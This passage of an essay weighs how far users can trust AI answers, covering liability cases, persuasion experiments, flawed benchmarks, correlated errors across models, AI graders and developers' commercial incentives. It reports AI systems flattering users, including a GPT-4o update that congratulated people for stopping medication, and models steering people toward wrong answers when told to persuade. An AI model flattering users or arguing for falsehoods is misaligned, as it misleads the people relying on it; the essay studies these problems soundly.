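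The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It didn't ask whether anyone at the airline understood how the chatbot produced its answers, so its standard was close to Peters's weaker sense of responsibility. But Air Canada owed Moffatt that care because he was a customer asking about the airline's own fares. If a general-purpose chatbot run by another company had given him the same wrong answer, he would have had no such claim against the airline.

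Professionals who use AI are responsible for its errors under the rules of their profession. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its false confirmation. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the invented decisions after others questioned them. By late 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded hundreds of cases involving invented material. Courts fine the lawyers because they signed the documents and could have looked up the citations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paid nothing in *Mata*. People who represent themselves in court can also face penalties, even though they have no training in checking citations.

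Claims against developers have had mixed results. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025. The Georgia court gave several reasons, including that the journalist hadn't believed the statement and that OpenAI had warned users about errors. Such a warning is honest, but it also shifts the consequences of a mistake onto whoever believes the answer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google over an AI-written search summary which stated, falsely according to the company, that the state's attorney general was suing it. Both cases concern damage to reputation, so a reader who lost money by acting on a false answer would need a different kind of claim.

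Other suits treat the chatbot as a defective product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the legal question open.

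The European Union has gone further by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume it. An AI system's opacity, which on Koskinen's account leaves nobody able to vouch for a result, can therefore help a claimant's case against the developer.

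The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt. Its preamble also states that information is not a product, which leaves a gap that matters particularly for AI answers. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish for pain. The newspaper printed "two to five hours" instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software, which the directive covers, but its maker could argue that the harm came from the information. Courts will have to decide whether to treat such harm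 as caused by defective software or by information.

Even a successful legal claim meets only part of what answerability requires, because whoever makes an error must also correct it. A retraction notice corrects the error for everyone who later looks up the paper, but the award in *Moffatt* went to one customer. Anyone else given the same answer would have had to discover the mistake and bring their own claim.

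## What can a user go on when judging an AI answer?

Jake Moffatt learned that Air Canada's chatbot had misled him only when the airline refused to pay, but users would rather know before they act on an answer. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging human experts. When they are applied to AI, two of them, agreement with other sources and freedom from bias, depend on how AI systems and their developers are related to one another. The other three concern a single system: the arguments it gives, how it does when qualified people test it, and its track record.

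### Arguments

Goldman treats a ready answer to every objection as a sign, though an uncertain one, that an expert knows the subject. It is some evidence because people find it hard to defend a position in detail without having studied it. Goldman also cites a warning from Scott Brewer, who wrote about expert testimony in court, that a confident manner is an especially bad guide where people pay a lot for it.

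An AI system's fluent defence of an answer may not mean that the answer is right, because the same system can often defend the opposite answer just as fluently. Experimenters use this ability when they tell a model which answer to argue for. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 steered people toward wrong answers more effectively than humans with a financial incentive did.

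Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems moved ratings about 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and elite debaters moved them about 8 points more. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

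The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

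These opinions were about policy, and the researchers had told the systems to persuade, so the results don't show that ordinary chatbots mislead people about facts. Most of the effect had also worn off when the researchers followed up five to ten months later. But people's feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. A user who feels well informed after a long, detailed answer therefore has little reason to treat that feeling as evidence that the answer is accurate.

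Explanations may not help users much even when the system hasn't been told to win an argument. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 54 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, and no type of explanation raised this above about 60 percent.

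In a study by Palod and colleagues, explanations written to justify an AI's answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61 to 75 percent, and of wrong answers from a little over half to 58 percent. They conclude that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but with 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could easily be chance. Participants who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong ones, about 47 percent. Asking a chatbot for the case against its own answer is easy and may help a little.

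An argument is better evidence when the user can check one of its steps. If a chatbot tells a tenant that she must give two months' notice because of a clause in her contract, she can read the clause. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that such systems pass on information that people have already justified, and that the systems have no reasons of their own. This account fits tenancy law better than a new mathematical proof, but where it fits, the original source is better evidence than the system's explanation.

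### Test scores

A user who can't judge an answer herself might look at the system's test results, much as a patient looks for a doctor's degree. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. A score is the share of answers marked correct for one version of a system, run in one particular way. To use the score to judge an answer to her own question, she has to assume that the marking was right, that the system hadn't seen the test questions in training, and that her question resembles them.

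In 2026, audits cast doubt on the first two assumptions for well-known benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems, and a system gets credit for a problem if its code passes a set of automatic checks. In February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions, so even a flawless programmer could fail roughly one in six of the benchmark's problems. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

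Epoch's own benchmark, FrontierMath, was flawed too. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of this collection of very hard mathematics problems, addressing errors in 42 percent of them.

Some of the faulty items caused right answers to be marked wrong, so the systems aren't necessarily worse than their scores. Publishing the faults also counts in the testers' favour. They can correct a benchmark and run the systems again, whereas nobody re-marks a doctor's final exams years later. But anyone who used a gap of a few points on the old versions to compare two systems was relying on a difference smaller than the errors in the test, and had no way to know it. Software and mathematics are also among the easiest subjects to mark automatically. Even if every item is sound, a high score in either is weak evidence that a system will answer a question on tenancy law correctly.

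### Track records

As with Goldman's eclipse, laypeople can judge an answer once the facts become plain. Users can check some AI answers within minutes, by seeing whether a spreadsheet formula gives a sensible total or whether directions lead to the station. But Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that the results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some questions about history or personal relationships are never decisively settled. If a tenant accepts a wrong summary of her contract and her landlord doesn't enforce the contract, she may never discover the error.

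Jones and colleagues tested what happens when users don't find out whether the AI was right. Students answered 30 puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answers to argue for, so that on the first four puzzles it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. On the fifth it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table gives the share who accepted the model's answer to the fifth puzzle.

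| Fifth puzzle | Student learned the correct answers? | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student had right and was very sure of | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One the student had right and was very sure of | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

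When the students weren't shown the correct answers, four errors in a row made no detectable difference (the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be chance). They trusted the model from the start, rather than gaining trust as it proved reliable, and stopped only when they learned that it had been wrong. Participants in another experiment did receive feedback, and they accepted an AI advisor's answer 83 percent of the time and a human advisor's 65 percent of the time.

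People who know something about a subject do catch some errors. On the first puzzle, usually one the participants felt sure about, the model persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The experiment was also a harder test than ordinary use, because the model's arguments were meant to persuade and the researchers had picked puzzles that people often get wrong. But an ordinary chatbot's occasional errors would form a less noticeable pattern than the errors of a model that is wrong every time.

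Even a user who checks carefully will have only a short record. A system that is wrong one time in ten still has a 12 percent chance of getting twenty answers in a row right, if its errors are independent. The record also comes mostly from questions the user could check, often because she already knew the subject. An accountant may have seen a chatbot answer fifty tax questions correctly before she asks it about her son's rash. She would know that a human tax expert's training doesn't cover rashes. But a chatbot answers both kinds of question in the same way, so its success with tax tells her little about whether it is right about the rash.

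### Published error rates

Organisations can keep the kind of record that individual users can't. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists assess more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports problems in every language and country tested. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a statement from one of the participating broadcasters, gives the main figures.

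- 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue.
- 31 percent had serious problems with sources, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.
- 20 percent had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

The 45 percent includes answers that the journalists marked down for lacking context or mixing opinion with fact, so it is not an error rate. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was campaigning in July for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI news, and it cites the same October 2025 figures. The finding about sources is probably the most useful to a layperson. Nearly a third of answers in this study had serious sourcing faults, even though a link looks like a reference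 that someone has checked. Few people open the links, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

Newer tests are more favourable, though they don't give a comparable rate. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports the results of putting the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established false claims, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the tests. But a user would struggle to spot the kind of errors they made. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini took the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals, but not those of 1 August itself. In mid-September DeepSeek still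 named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

Several chatbots also answered the same question correctly on some days and wrongly on others. A user who asked only once might have seen a correct answer from a system that later got the question wrong. Asking again in a new conversation is an easy way to check for this. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though a system can also repeat the same mistake every time.

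Chatbots do worse on new rumours. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims just before publishing its articles on those claims, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing the article, so their later accuracy depended on someone having checked the claims.

### Weighing an answer against other evidence

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether an answer from a system with a good record should replace the user's own reasons, as Zagzebski thinks an expert's should, or be added to them. Lange accepts that a system can be an authority if it is reliable enough, but he thinks that replacing one's own reasons (preemption) is riskier with AI than with people. A doctor facing a case beyond her competence may hesitate or contradict herself, and colleagues can partly reconstruct her reasoning,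 but many AI systems give no such signs. He therefore wants users to treat the answer as one reason among others, and to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations.

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

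Otherwise, she should defer. This looks like preemption with exceptions, but the user keeps her own reasons and can still use them, for instance by putting them to the system and asking again. A system that tends to tell users what they want to hear may then change its answer when it shouldn't. Lange thinks that having to watch for these situations would also keep professionals from losing their skills. His rule suits a radiologist, who can look at the scan herself and knows what the software's makers tested it on.

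The advice to weigh an AI answer rather than defer to it is much harder to apply when the user has nothing to weigh it against. For example, a woman who has just started a new heart drug might ask a general-purpose chatbot whether she can keep taking a herbal sleep remedy, and the chatbot says yes. She has no prior opinion, so weighing the answer and adopting it come to the same thing. If she starts at fifty-fifty and the system is right nine times in ten on such questions, whichever answer is correct, she should be 90 percent confident in its answer either way. Lange himself says that full deference is most compelling for a layperson with no prior beliefs or reasons.

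The four situations don't help her either. She doesn't know whether anyone has validated the chatbot on drug interactions or what errors it tends to make, and she hasn't asked anyone who might disagree. Her years of kidney trouble may be a relevant reason, but she doesn't mention them because she doesn't know that the kidneys affect how long some drugs stay in the body. If she took the absence of warning signs as permission to defer, she would be deferring because she doesn't know enough to notice any.

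Lange's rule avoids this result only because it applies to systems already shown to be reliable in the field, and he thinks few current systems would easily qualify. So whether this woman can rely on the chatbot's answer depends almost entirely on whether somebody has measured how often it is right about drug interactions and published the result where she can find it. Without that figure, the answer gives her a good question to ask a pharmacist. Until she can ask one, skipping the remedy will probably mean a bad night's sleep, but taking it because of a wrong "yes" could do her far more harm.

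## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

The woman with the new heart drug could ask a second chatbot, made by a different company, the same question. A second yes would add much support only if this chatbot would often have answered no when the first was wrong, though she will probably feel reassured either way. Researchers test this by giving many AI systems the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

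### How often wrong answers match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of language models (the systems behind chatbots) by test score. The company Hugging Face runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, HELM. For each pair of models, they looked only at multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly, since correct answers will often match anyway, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

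| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. When both models in a pair missed a question, every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than chance. Some matches are easy to explain, such as the 97 percent between two Llama models from Meta, one of which is based on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

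When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models were also more likely to agree on a wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, sharing a company raised the rate of matching errors by only about 2 percentage points, while being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 5. So choosing a second chatbot from a rival company may help less than one would expect.

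Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They calculated how much more often two models agree than independent models with the same accuracies would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. However, the 130 models came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so this is not fully independent confirmation of their finding.

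The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met might choose the same one. Models can also favor a particular answer letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for such preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models, but had too few shared errors to settle the question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, traced most of the letter preference across 24 models to one very small model, so the preference may not be widespread.

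The leaderboard models are also old. They include Llama 3.1 and others from 2024 or earlier, so the 60 percent figure may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

### Newer models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three much more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better answer in 400 pairs, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, the three models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Five small models were right only 66 percent of the time on the same pairs, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

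These figures are uncertain because each of the three leading models made only about 30 errors, and some of those may have been mistakes in the labels. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, every model that judges those pairs correctly will be marked wrong on them. That could account for a quarter of the errors of a model that scores 92 percent. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect, but they tested this on the weaker models, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels hardly matter. The correlation persisted on a second dataset, about safety, where the three leading models made more errors. They were right only 71 percent of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

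Other recent studies also found that different models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice legal questions, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They adjusted for tempting wrong options, using how often other models' wrong answers coincided on each question, and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. Their adjustment does not account for some questions being harder for every model, which would explain part of the excess.

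Models also give similar responses to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, and the average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

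Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look fairly similar on this scale. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline explains only part of the similarity. In their own test of newer models, 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river.

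Tieman and Markou found that similarity in meaning between two models' open-ended answers did not predict whether they would share wrong answers on a test. So two chatbots could write almost identical poems and still make different mistakes about medicine.

### What an agreed answer is worth

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64 percent of questions and both wrong on 4 percent. When both are wrong, they will pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, so they will agree on a wrong answer for 1.3 percent of questions. Of the answers they agree on, 1.3 / (64 + 1.3), or about 2 percent, will be wrong.

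The table compares this with two cases in which the models pick the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, as on HELM. In the last column, the models also tend to fail on the same questions. The 15 percent in that column is an assumption for illustration.

| Share of all questions | Independent errors | Both wrong on 4%, matching 60% of the time | Both wrong on 15%, matching 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
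| Both right | 64% | 64% | 75% |
| Same wrong answer | 1.3% | 2.4% | 9% |
| Different answers | 34.7% | 33.6% | 16% |
| **Chance that an agreed answer is wrong** | **2%** | **4%** | **11%** |

On its own, the 60 percent figure only a little increases the chance that an answer is wrong when two models agree on it. Most of the increase comes from models failing on the same questions. Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't capture how often this happens because it includes only questions that both models got wrong. Even in the worst case, agreement still helps, cutting the chance of error from 20 percent to 11, though someone who assumed the models' errors were independent would put it at 2 percent.

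In a similar calculation using the figures for recent models, two judges are each right 92 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When they agree on a choice, it will be wrong about 5 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if their errors were independent. Agreement from a second model therefore cuts the error rate by a bit more than a third, while agreement from an independent model would cut it by about nine-tenths.

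### When one model grades another

Developers often use one AI system to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose the first model in the example above grades the second, and passes an answer whenever it would have given the same one. Of every 100 answers from the second model, 20 are wrong. A grader with independent errors would pass about one of these, but the grader in the last column would pass nine.

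The grader in the last column would miss nearly half of the errors, but its overall score would not show this. It would pass 84 answers out of 100, which is close to the second model's true accuracy of 80 percent. The independent grader would pass only 65, because it rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong itself.

When Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

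Goel and colleagues had nine AI models grade written answers without seeing the correct ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 percent right compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

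The same problem may arise when a model revises its answer after seeing another model's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that, among sources with the same error rate, the most misleading is one whose errors match the wrong answers a model already leans toward. Such a source would tend to confirm the model's mistakes.

### Why the errors are shared

Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes, partly because developers keep the details of their training secret. The likeliest causes are these:

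1. Overlapping web data. Language models learn by predicting text, and developers collect much of that text from the same public websites. If a false claim is common on the web, models from several companies can learn it.
2. Training on other models' output. Developers use existing models to write and label training examples, and AI-written text on the web also finds its way into later training data. The new model may then copy the older one's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the phrases that different models share.
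3. Similar methods and raters. Developers refine their models using people's or other models' ratings of answers. If raters at different companies all prefer long, confident answers, the models may pick up the same faults.
4. Shared benchmarks. Developers compete on the same tests. A test that gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer rewards guessing, and a weakness that no popular test covers can persist in every model.

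The evidence is mixed on whether refining models makes their mistakes more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models that developers had refined to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues refined three small models on preferences, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Because the training was so brief and the models were so small, this result is weak evidence about what happens at a large company. Developers' shared commercial incentives could also lead them to build models with the same faults.

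Some of the errors that AI systems share come from human writing, and others come from how the systems are trained. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. The models may have learned these errors from biased reference works, though matching answers alone can't show that. A model whose tests rewarded guessing may also state a guess as fact, even if it has read nothing false.

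How easily people can catch an error depends partly on its source. If the models learned a mistake from the web, a user who looks it up there may find it confirmed, and a human expert may believe it too. The expert is more likely to notice a mistake that the training process itself introduced, because she learned the subject in another way.

#### Model collapse

Errors can also build up when developers train each new model on text from the previous one. Researchers call the resulting loss of information model collapse. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences about a drug mentions a rare side effect, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of its sentences about the drug, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the side effect. In that case, the next model cannot learn about it, and neither can any later model trained only on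 that model's output. Each model also adds its own errors, which the next one learns as if they were facts.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024, when models trained on earlier models' text produced nonsense after several generations. But they had mostly replaced the human text with the models' text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding the models' text to the original human text instead. Developers have good reason to keep their human text, so complete collapse seems unlikely. A more realistic worry is that rare facts will make up a shrinking share of the text that every developer collects, so that many systems forget the same ones, such as a drug's rare side effect.

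### Accuracy can matter more than independence

A source that shares other sources' errors may still be the best one available. If five independent sources are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time, so a single source that is right 90 percent of the time does better. In the Colombian law test, the best model scored 90.5 percent, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3 percent.

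Hossain and colleagues compared the three leading models with a panel of 11 models that included those three and five small, much less accurate ones. The larger panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and the three leading models to 1.4. But on the first dataset, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the larger panel. On the safety dataset, where the leading models had a smaller advantage in accuracy, the larger panel did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0. So independence helps most where no model is much better than the rest.

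Kim and colleagues simulated companies using models to choose job applicants. The companies hired the best-qualified applicants most often when each used a recent model, even though recent models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. But the shared errors hurt some applicants. When 20 companies each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the companies had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 percent would have missed out. Some of those rejected may have been unsuited to the job, but those whom the models misjudged would have had little chance of a better result elsewhere.

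The argument from accuracy also depends on the user knowing which model is best. Someone who knows nothing about Colombian law and picks one of the 15 models can't tell whether it is the one that scored 90.5 percent.

### Are human experts more independent?

Human experts share errors too, so the question is whether AI systems share more of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On those figures, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5.

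Two things weaken the comparison. The human figures come from a 2014 paper in which people answered different questions. Forecasters also share some unavoidable errors, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely was wrong in the same direction.

Wenger and Kenett compared people with models directly on creative tasks and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. But creative answers aren't errors, and people in general are likely to be more varied than specialists with the same training. A fair test would put the same medical questions to many doctors and many AI systems, then compare how correlated the errors are within each group. None of the studies described here did that, so it is plausible but unproven that AI systems share more errors than doctors do.

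There are far fewer AI systems than doctors, so one system's mistake could affect more people even if two systems were no more alike than two doctors. A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers her own patients, but other doctors will mostly remember it correctly. If a chatbot has learned the wrong dose, it may give it to everyone who asks.

### Can developers make models differ?

The similarity between models depends partly on how developers build them, so developers could try to reduce it. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes, so developers would themselves benefit from variety. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the variety of creative answers just by changing the prompt, though more varied wording may not make models' errors more independent.

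Tieman and Markou use file-compression software to find models that make different mistakes. If two models' answers share many patterns, a file containing both sets will compress to little more than the compressed size of one. They used this to measure how much models' answers to 100 open-ended requests differed, after correcting for differences in how often characters appear. Pairs whose answers differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. The excess of shared errors over chance, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, fell from about 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the most different. The method needs only the models' answers, so outsiders could use it without a developer's help. But it predicted shared errors only modestly, and nobody has yet shown that choosing pairs this way makes their combined answers more accurate.

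For now, giving a system different evidence may be easier than making it a different kind of system. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability will have to improve through better models or through tying their answers to documents, not through consensus. The woman with the heart drug still has reason to ask a second chatbot, but if both answer yes, she would learn more from the drug's package leaflet than from a third chatbot.

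## Do the shared commercial incentives of AI developers count against their systems' answers?

The company that sells the heart drug also writes its package leaflet. The woman can still give the leaflet a lot of weight, because a medicines regulator has to approve the text and patients can sue a company that hides a known danger. A chatbot's answer also comes from a company with something to sell, but no regulator has read it. Besides sharing training data, AI developers make money in similar ways, and some of these could reward untrue answers.

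### What an interest does to a claim

When a used-car dealer says a car is in good condition, his interest in the sale weakens his word, because he would probably say the same about a bad car. But his interest is not evidence that the car is bad. If he praises good and bad cars equally often, his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the buyer's confidence.

A commercial interest can bias what people say without making them lie. Goldman mentions expert witnesses whom defence lawyers hire again and again. Such a witness needs a reputation for strong testimony, and this can affect what she sincerely believes. But an interest does no harm when it gives someone a reason to be accurate. A car dealer who has to pay for any repairs in the first year, for example, has good reason to be right about the engine.

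Medical researchers have measured how much financial interests matter. In a 1999 cancer-drug study that Goldman cites, 38 percent of conclusions were unfavourable with nonprofit funding, compared with 5 percent with company funding. Suppose that the nonprofit reports were always right and that the companies studied equally good drugs. Of every 100 drugs, 38 would deserve an unfavourable report, but the companies would give one to only five of those 38, and so would pass 95 drugs in all. Someone who knew only that a company's study had passed a drug could be 65 percent confident in it (62/95), compared with 62 percent before. An unfavourable report from a company would be far stronger evidence, since the company had a strong reason not to publish it.

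The real bias may be smaller, because companies can drop unpromising drugs before paying for a study. The 1999 study also covered only 44 economic analyses of whether the drugs were worth their cost. But later work supports its finding. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, of 48 papers comparing industry-sponsored research with other research. The sponsored studies were more likely to report that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms. Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017 and found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to have favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias, so even a trained reader using those checks could have missed the problem.

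A second opinion is the usual remedy, but it works badly if the second source has the same interest. In the example above, a pass from another company that also profited from the drug would raise confidence only to 68 percent, even if its researchers had never spoken to the first team. A source with the opposite interest is much more useful. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Four of the nine reviews by authors without financial ties to the food industry reached favourable conclusions, compared with 18 of the 22 by authors with such ties. The other four of those 22 all had funding from the sweetener makers' competitors.

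So it matters whether rival AI companies would gain from the same wrong answer. A developer's interest could affect an answer in at least four ways, and rivals don't share all of them equally.

### Answers that please the user

Developers refine language models partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree. This is the main explanation for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written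 sycophantic answer over a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it far more sycophantic. Users posted screenshots of the model praising absurd business ideas and congratulating people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in trials seemed to like the new version, so the company released it.

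The episode shows that users' approval can lead a developer to release a worse model and that customers can force a correction, though the flattery was so crude that people joked about it. Milder flattery could last much longer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models on questions about people's own behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human respondents did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

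Many of these questions were about quarrels and other personal matters, so the results don't show how often models distort facts to please someone. But every developer wants users to come back, so if a woman asks three chatbots whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, all three may say yes for that reason. A charity that trained its model on users' ratings would have the same problem, so profit isn't the only cause.

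### Advertising

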